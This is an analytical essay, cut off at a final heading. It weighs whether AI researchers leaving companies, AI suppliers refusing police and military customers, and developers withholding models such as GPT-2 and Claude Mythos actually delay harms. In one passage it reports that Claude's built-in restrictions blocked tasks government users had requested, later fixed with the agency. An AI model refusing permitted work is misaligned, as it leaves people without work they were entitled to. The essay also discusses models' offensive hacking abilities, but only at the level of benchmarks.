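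Bengio rejects the claim that the United States must build self-improving AI before China does, and each American company's claim that only it would use such AI morally. He argues that no company, and neither country, is ready to build it safely. But if a careful company would do much less damage than a careless one, this does not refute the companies' argument, even though none of them is ready.

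He accepts that employees have real reasons to stay, because they have far more information and resources than the public. Benton says many stay because they worry that if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place". 凤凰网科技 reports that Amodei still makes a similar argument about whole companies.

Both sides depend on assumptions about hiring. Bengio has to assume that companies would struggle to replace the people who leave, or that those people's safety work does more to get models released than to make them safe. People who argue for staying have to assume that a replacement would be skilled enough to keep the company moving but would care less about safety. Scruples may be scarcer than skill, so this is possible, but it depends on the job. A less scrupulous researcher in Coxon's post would run much the same experiments. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith,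 2025) describes a move to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, and somebody with different values might design a rather different one.

The effect of leaving also depends on what the researcher does next and what her replacement was doing before. Suppose a safety researcher finds 10 serious faults a year in her company's models. If she leaves, and her replacement finds six while she finds five as an outside evaluator, the total rises from 10 to 11. But if the replacement was already finding three a year elsewhere, the total falls from 13 to 11. Researchers who leave could work at LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio therefore has an interest in persuading people to leave, while Amodei has an interest in keeping them.

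The worry about worse replacements applies more strongly to Bengio's general appeal than to one resignation. A company that loses a single safety researcher can probably hire another who cares about safety, but if hundreds leave and their friends refuse to apply, it has to choose from people who care less. Losing that many people would also disrupt the company far more, unless AI systems can do the missing work. Amodei writes that progress has sped up since the summer mainly because of AI's ability to build the next generation of AI, so a company may soon need fewer of the people who leave.

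The second disagreement is about influence inside the company. Staying does some good only if managers sometimes change their plans because of what safety staff tell them. Google employees helped end the company's work on Project Maven, a military contract, mostly by protesting while they still worked there. Amodei (2026) gives an example of staff influence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

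If Amodei is right, companies notice when they lose a few people they wanted, which suggests that researchers aren't easy to replace. The same pressure should work on Anthropic when somebody resigns and explains why. But he is describing candidates who turn down one AI company for another. A company can win them back by adopting the practice, but that won't work on someone who objects to building the technology at all.

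Bengio's side has to assume that people inside the companies have too little influence to matter, and those who stay provide some support for this. Hubinger has a senior post and still says that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to solve the central problem. Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. But neither shows what the companies would have done without their safety teams, and a safety team can be useful even if it loses most arguments.

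Employees who leave can also keep some of the access that Bengio gives as a reason to stay. Benton now works at METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. Amodei names METR as the kind of evaluator that should work inside the companies. An evaluator working inside Anthropic may see much of what an employee sees, though like most employees, he can't decide what the company trains next.

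The remaining disagreement is about public attention. Someone who resigns to warn the public has to assume that people will listen, and Coxon's 169 million views are a poor guide to how many will. Leike and Sharma are among the best-known cases, yet they reached a small fraction of that number. Most people who leave a company get no coverage. If hundreds answered Bengio's call, newspapers might report the total but would be unlikely to interview each person.

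People who had stayed also helped Coxon reach his audience. paddo argues that Coxon's thread spread so widely because Hubinger and other current employees confirmed what he had said. Hubinger's reply also shows that an employee, at least at Anthropic, can speak bluntly about the danger without resigning first.

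## What happened when AI suppliers refused police and military customers?

When a company refuses a customer, the customer has to replace a whole supplier, not just one researcher. Three refusals are documented well enough in public to follow what happened next: Google's decision in 2018 to leave a Pentagon drone project, three large companies' decisions in 2020 to stop selling facial recognition to the police, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. Other suppliers were available in all three cases, but the Pentagon needed seven months to switch from Anthropic.

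### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped build software that picked out vehicles and other objects in the footage, and described this as a non-offensive use. Most employees found out about the contract in early 2018. More than 3,000 signed a letter asking Google to end it, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company wouldn't renew the contract when it expired the following March.

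The Pentagon therefore had nine months' notice and several companies to turn to. Clarifai, a small image-recognition firm, was already working on Maven. Anduril, a new weapons company, had joined by the time Google's contract ended. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, had joined by the end of 2019. Amazon and Microsoft later took subcontracts.

Nobody appears to have measured whether Google's exit delayed Maven, but it didn't stop the project from growing. In 2024 a US official said Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and the Pentagon gave Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. Greene had told her staff Google's contract was worth only $9 million, although leaked emails showed colleagues expected far more to follow.

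The refusal changed Google's own conduct, at least for a while, but there is no sign that it changed the terms on which other companies worked. Within a week of Greene's announcement, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Four months later Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit those principles.

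Google had made this promise by itself and could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement. In February 2025 it deleted the list of uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and a colleague explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Rivals had also been working on military AI in 2018, but Google now treated the competition as a reason to take part.

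### Three companies stop selling to the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on facial recognition within four days of one another.

| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What it did later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering general-purpose facial recognition | Took a £54.7 million contract in 2023 for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching |
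| Amazon | No police use of its facial recognition for a year | Extended the ban indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft | No sales to US police until a national law, grounded in human rights, governs the technology | Barred US police in 2024 from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition |

Amazon's and Microsoft's promises lasted well beyond the news that prompted them, but they left gaps. In early 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, the product Amazon's ban covered. Amazon replied that the ban applied to matching faces in criminal investigations, whereas the FBI had listed its use as finding things such as weapons in images. IBM similarly argued that its British work was compatible with its promise because the system wasn't for mass surveillance.

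The police lost very little. Microsoft said it had never sold facial recognition to a US police department, and Amazon had few known police customers, the best known being a sheriff's office in Oregon. Most forces bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and DataWorks Plus. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after DataWorks Plus software, running algorithms from NEC and Rank One, produced a false match. None of those three companies joined the withdrawal. In the displacement formula, the amount withheld, *Q*, was so small that the share others replaced hardly mattered.

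Another vendor, Clearview AI, did see an opportunity. It lets police search billions of photographs that it copied from websites without asking permission. That June, its chief executive said it would stay in the market. By its own count, about 2,400 US police agencies used it in 2020 and 3,100 the next year. Few of the agencies it gained can have switched from Amazon, which had so few police customers, and the hunt for people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 also brought Clearview business. But any force that did switch moved to a supplier with fewer scruples than Amazon.

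A lawsuit restrained Clearview more than its competitors' example did. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States, or to Illinois police for five years. Amazon had hoped its one-year ban would give Congress time to write rules for everybody. Congress passed none that year, though some states did. As with the city bans, it is hard to separate the companies' influence from that of the protests.

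### Anthropic keeps two limits

Anthropic refused much less than Google had. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks people without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed.

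In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put similar wording in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for opposing mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to the weapons was mainly that today's models are too unreliable to run them. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, and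 said that the Pentagon had turned down an offer to work together on reliability.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but also told him that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". This was the replaceability objection, made by a customer. Hegseth said that if Anthropic didn't agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply it. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as a necessity. The second threat also suggests that Hegseth was less confident about his other vendors than he sounded, because he wouldn't need to compel a supplier he could easily replace.

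On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

### What OpenAI agreed to

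OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": the two limits that Anthropic had wanted and a third on high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. The parts of the contract that OpenAI published are worded less absolutely than these red lines.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare, whether or not it is lawful | The AI may not independently direct such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
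| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, whether or not it is lawful | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Everything else | Permitted unless the usage policy forbids it | Permitted if lawful |
| Ways to enforce the limits | The contract | The contract, access only through the cloud, OpenAI's own safety filters and security-cleared staff |

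OpenAI's clause on weapons forbids only what some other rule already forbids. The Pentagon directive it cites permits autonomous weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If the Pentagon decides that a weapon meets that standard while choosing its own targets, OpenAI's wording seems to permit it. OpenAI argues that its deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need the model on board and it supplies the model only through the cloud. A drone that has lost its radio link may well need an onboard model, but the cloud-only deployment is an engineering arrangement that could change with the next contract.

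The two companies ended up much closer on surveillance. OpenAI's first version didn't mention purchased data, the practice that most worried Amodei. After widespread criticism (The Intercept, 2026), OpenAI negotiated an addition within days that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans with commercially acquired information. OpenAI also says that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use its services. Its terms cover only what users do on purpose, which leaves accidental surveillance open. Anthropic had warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

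OpenAI also claims its contract has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. This claim has some merit on enforcement, because Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the Pentagon and couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude. OpenAI runs its own filters and says it can check for violations independently. A narrower ban that the supplier can check might prevent more harm than a broad one that it can't, but outsiders can't test this because the usage and the rest of the contract are secret.

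OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight firms for its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and the start-up Reflection (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) reports that these deals allow "any lawful use". It isn't public whether the other seven firms obtained anything like OpenAI's additions. Google had earlier left Maven over a $9 million contract, and was now helping to replace a company that had refused on narrower grounds.

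### Replacing Claude took seven months

The Pentagon could sign a contract with another supplier in an evening, but it couldn't move the work to that supplier as quickly. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that in February Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official admitted that it would be difficult to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government uses.

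On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Two weeks later, Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reported that users thought it could take much longer. By then the Pentagon had begun to bring in OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the last classified work was about to move off Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a BBC report of 5 October, says that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, but had missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained it.

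The work got worse in the meantime. Staff went back to Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets that Claude had been doing, a change one official called wasteful, according to the Air Force Times. Developers lost a coding tool they used widely, though another senior official thought they shouldn't have depended on a single tool. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Palantir had to rework part of the system that grew out of Project Maven, because it had built prompts and workflows with Claude.

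Switching models also carries risks. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which of its answers to double-check. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* worries that people will trust the new model too much at first, because they will still be watching for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. This risk should fade as they get used to the new model. Quality would suffer in the long term only if the replacements remained worse than Claude, and they may not have.

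Losing a supplier can also weaken a customer's bargaining position. Suppose two caterers offer to run a school canteen, one for £90,000 a year and the other for £100,000. If the cheaper one withdraws because it won't serve fizzy drinks, the school loses more than £10,000, because the other caterer can now raise its price. In the long run, though, the Pentagon's position probably improved. It had one model on its classified networks in February and agreements with eight companies in May, though some of the eight mainly supply chips or data centres. It was already negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI before the break, so it might have gained most of them anyway. Either way, the next company that wants to keep a limit will have less leverage than Anthropic did, unless it has something the others lack.

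In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the administration was still defending the label in court while working out how to adopt Mythos. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that by September the Commerce Secretary was describing Anthropic and Trump as "in tune", while a Pentagon official insisted that the label still applied.

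None of this shows whether the refusal prevented any surveillance or any killing by a machine. Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, its two limits had never hindered the military's use of Claude. The refusal prevented nothing if the Pentagon didn't want to do either thing. If it did, it now has other suppliers, and the effect depends on how their contracts and filters work in practice.

### What the dispute did to Anthropic and to the law

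Google's refusal had mostly cost it business. The government tried to make Anthropic's refusal cost considerably more. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the label, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Anthropic was a litigant when it made these forecasts, and a large loss helped its case. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that it still had its federal contracts. Lin attributed that to her order of 26 March, which had suspended the measures.

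The Pentagon applied its label under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, and a different court reviewed each use. Lin ruled on the first in August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, had given the company no proper chance to respond, and had misapplied a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She also rejected Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

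The second label rests on a 2018 supply-chain security law. A federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label in April, citing the active military conflict, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of its opinions about regulating AI.

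On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The military and its contractors still can't use Claude for military work.

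The two judgments matter to other companies that might refuse. If Lin's view prevails, the Pentagon can drop a supplier that won't accept its terms but can't try to ruin it for arguing in public. If the appeals ruling stands, a company can receive the label just for declining a term the Pentagon considers essential. Associations of government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. That fear could make refusals rarer, even if the company that refused hoped to encourage others.

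The dispute had a more useful effect on OpenAI's contract. OpenAI might have negotiated the same protections privately, but it published its wording the day after Anthropic's exclusion, compared itself with Anthropic at length, and tightened the surveillance clause after a few days of criticism. That is reasonable evidence that the public argument improved a competitor's terms, even though the Pentagon still got much the same technology. Neither Google's departure from Maven nor the 2020 withdrawals offer an equally clear example of this effect.

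### Should a vendor set the limits?

One of the government's arguments did not depend on finding another supplier. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. On this argument, a company that forbids a lawful use of AI is overruling the people whose job it was to decide. The appeals court took a similar view, naming the president and the Secretary of War as the people who must weigh the risks.

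Officials also had practical complaints, telling Axios that the military couldn't argue with a vendor over individual uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks government users had requested. One case involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

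The argument is strongest against a supplier that could interfere during an operation. The Pentagon at first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off, but Lin found that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government later argued instead that Anthropic could sabotage a future version. The argument is weaker against a supplier that states its limits before signing, because the Pentagon can buy from somebody else, and refusing work one considers dangerous is not the same as controlling the customer's operations. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, and he offered to help with the handover.

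Amodei's reply about the law is harder to settle. He thinks some surveillance is legal only because Congress has not caught up with AI. He may be right, but many companies dislike some law, and a public official could fairly answer that he should persuade Congress to change it. Congress would first need to know what it was regulating. In July, a *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the guardrails in its AI contracts. Officials who want Congress to set the limits have some obligation to show it the contracts.

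Hegseth's two main claims also weaken each other, because Anthropic's refusal was never a veto if many other vendors would do the same work. It came closest to one in February, when the military had no other model on its classified systems. By October the Pentagon had removed that power by replacing Claude. The democratic objection to a vendor's refusal is therefore most serious when the vendor is hardest to replace, which is also when refusing achieves the most.

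## How long does holding back a model delay the same capability elsewhere?

The Pentagon took seven months to replace a model that already had rivals. When a developer holds back a model that has no equal yet, this usually delays the same capability elsewhere, and the length of that delay can be partly measured.

### The lead and the slowing

Suppose two developers are working on a model that can hold a convincing phone conversation in anybody's voice. The leader would finish on 1 January and the runner-up on 1 April. If the leader stops, the world first gets such a model on 1 April, so the delay equals the leader's three-month lead. But the runner-up may have been learning from the leader by reading its papers or experimenting with its products. If losing those lessons costs the runner-up two months, it finishes on 1 June and the delay is five months. In general, when the leader stops for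 good,

delay = lead + slowing of the followers.

A leader that stops for only two months delays the model by two months at most.

If the runner-up stops instead, the first model still arrives on 1 January. That matters more for some harms than for others. Some can start with the first system, because a gang needs only one copy to empty a bank account, while others grow with the number of systems in use. Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 scam calls a month with each developer's model, and those who lose one model don't switch to the other.

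| Who stops | First scam call | Scam calls that year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | January | 210,000 |
| The runner-up | January | 120,000 |
| The leader | June | 70,000 |

The runner-up's refusal prevents 90,000 later calls but doesn't delay the first one. If some fraudsters do switch, that displacement reduces the number prevented, as it did for the fireworks shop.

A developer can also hold back a model by training it but not releasing it. This postpones harms that require public access, but not those that can happen as soon as the model exists, such as a spy stealing its parameters. In the three best-documented cases, the company had already trained the model.

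### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released bigger versions in May and August and the largest on 5 November.

OpenAI had published a paper explaining how the model worked and how it had gathered the training text, so other people could replicate the model without the file. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained his own version and would publish it, but he decided not to after talking to OpenAI. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On 22 August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same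 size, which they thought anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 of computing.

The public therefore waited about six months for an equivalent, and OpenAI's last ten weeks of holding back added very little. It isn't clear that the wait prevented anything. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. But OpenAI's caution did influence the replicators' choices, because it led Leahy to change his mind. If he hadn't, the wait might have been closer to four months.

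### The chatbot Anthropic kept back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it didn't want to speed up AI development. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google and Microsoft soon hurried to release their own chatbots. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

If Anthropic would otherwise have released Claude as soon as it was ready, the public waited six to nine months for a chatbot of this kind. Google had also kept LaMDA, a conversational model it announced in 2021, from the general public, so the date when people first got such a chatbot depended on whichever capable company was least willing to wait.

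Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot probably did almost nothing to delay similar models elsewhere. In April 2022 Anthropic had published a paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant with human feedback, along with much of the data, and OpenAI had already published similar work. Holding the chatbot back may even have sped them up. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and didn't want to be second. If so, OpenAI's knowledge of the model helped start the kind of race that Anthropic had held it back to avoid.

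### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos had found a flaw that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic was trying to gain time, because it expected that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

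InfoQ (2026) noted that Reddit users were soon comparing the decision with GPT-2 and asking whether it was marketing. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the decision a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Published tests give him partial support. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs simulated attacks on small company networks that have no active defenders. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of them, a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also came out in April, completed it in three. Developers could buy access to GPT-5.5, as the price comparison in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* shows, so within weeks a rival product could carry out the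 same attack, though less reliably. But only Mythos Preview completed AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", and it also scored highest on two academic tests of turning flaws into working attacks. Mythos was ahead at attacking, but perhaps not by much at finding flaws, since Anthropic itself says many public models can find them in large numbers.

GPT-5.5 still ran on OpenAI's computers, where the company could watch for misuse and ban users. The Chinese company Z.ai gave up that kind of control over its own model, GLM-5.2, when it released the weights in June. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks a safety group gave it. Uren (2026) argued that month in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments had been right to stop expecting only well-behaved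 people to have such tools.

Uren was probably a few months early. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 got about as far in "The Last Ones" as a Claude model from the previous November. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Its successor came closer in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's newer public model, Fable 5, on CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting them. Z.ai ran the comparison itself, then held back the parameters for two weeks while it tested its safeguards.

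Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on a combined index of hacking ability. In August, that made it about as capable as the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. By that measure, defenders with access to Mythos had at least four and a half months before anyone could download an equally capable model.

### What defenders did with the time

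Companies that owned their code used the time well. Anthropic said in a progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions before with an earlier Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks released five times its usual number of patches.

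Patching went much more slowly for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By the same date, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. Later counts of patched flaws differ. In September, Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 while its detailed public ledger listed 202. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the ledger's figure at 217 in November, out of 37,966 findings. At the end of that month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave Anthropic's own total as 629.

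Comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings is unfair to the project, because nobody had checked most of the findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 5,276 findings in the ledger had survived checking, so maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of those. Anthropic's total of fixes is about 12 per cent of the 5,087 flaws the company was then counting. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. Even so, maintainers had not fixed most of the known flaws in open-source projects when the first comparable open-weight models were arriving.

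A longer delay would have helped only if people could have used the extra time. In October, Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws and that human checking was the bottleneck. Passing unchecked reports to maintainers moves the work to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, checked 34 such reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

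Attackers can also learn from the fixes. Epoch AI reported in October that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned Mozilla's published fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000.

Other people can find the same flaws that Anthropic finds. Garrity counted 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gave maintainers 30 days, down from 90, before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, says Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. So Anthropic now expects a flaw to stay secret for a much shorter time than it did in April.

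### How far behind are the followers?

The gap between closed and open-weight models is the easiest to measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a public closed model first reached an open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because nobody released a better open model.

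Other groups use different tests. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish.

| Published | Source | Ability compared | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
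| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days |

The general lag has stayed at three to four months for over a year. Before that it was sometimes longer. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. The cybersecurity figures are harder to compare. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so its July figure seemed to show open models catching up quickly. But AISI warned that open models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made, and the longer lag Epoch AI reported in October is consistent with that warning.

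All of these figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released, as Raschka points out.

Using any of these lags as the leader's lead in the formula would be a mistake. If a leading closed company stops, its first replacement is likely to be another closed company, which may be only weeks behind, as OpenAI was in April. The date of the first open-weight equivalent depends on the company building it, so the leader's refusal delays that date only by as much as it slows that company.

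The delay before others match a frontier model is also an awkward argument for building one. AISI treats this delay as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before everybody has something similar. If Anthropic had never trained Mythos Preview, Mozilla would have had fewer tools in April, and Z.ai might still have released GLM-5.3 on about the same day. The argument works for software flaws, because defenders can find them with the same model that attackers would use. It is weaker where the model doesn't help defenders, and it fails where the first model is already dangerous, whoever has it.

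### What followers learn from the leader

The slowing is the least certain part of the formula. Followers learn from a leader in at least three ways, and holding back a model affects each differently.

Followers learn from what the leader publishes. OpenAI's paper was enough for two graduates to rebuild GPT-2, so withholding a model causes little delay if the method is already published. The leading American companies now publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019, but Chinese developers publish more, so a follower without one leader's papers can still learn from other followers.

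Trailing developers also train on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. Stanford's Alpaca learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, and the project cost less than $600. Researchers at Berkeley found soon afterwards that models trained this way reproduced the original's style much better than its knowledge. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

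Nobody can distil a model without access to it, so a restricted release should slow distillation. But followers can still distil the leader's public models, and some training doesn't require another model to learn from. Axios reports that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 at hacking by letting it practise in controlled environments. The cybersecurity lag may have been longer in October because followers couldn't distil Mythos, but it may equally have been because Mythos was such a large advance.

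Third, a follower learns that something can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users and kept the training method secret. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 130 days later, by Raschka's measure. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, but it is much easier to spend millions on an approach once a competitor has shown that it works.

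Anthropic provided that proof when it announced Mythos Preview with test scores and examples. It could hardly have recruited 50 organisations to fix their software without telling anyone why. A developer that never builds the model, and doesn't reveal that it believes it could, gives followers less evidence. Its silence could delay them by years if they rely on leaders to show which expensive ideas work, but it might delay them by a few weeks if they are already running the same experiments. The two months in the example were an assumption, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of the delay.

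### Keeping fission quiet

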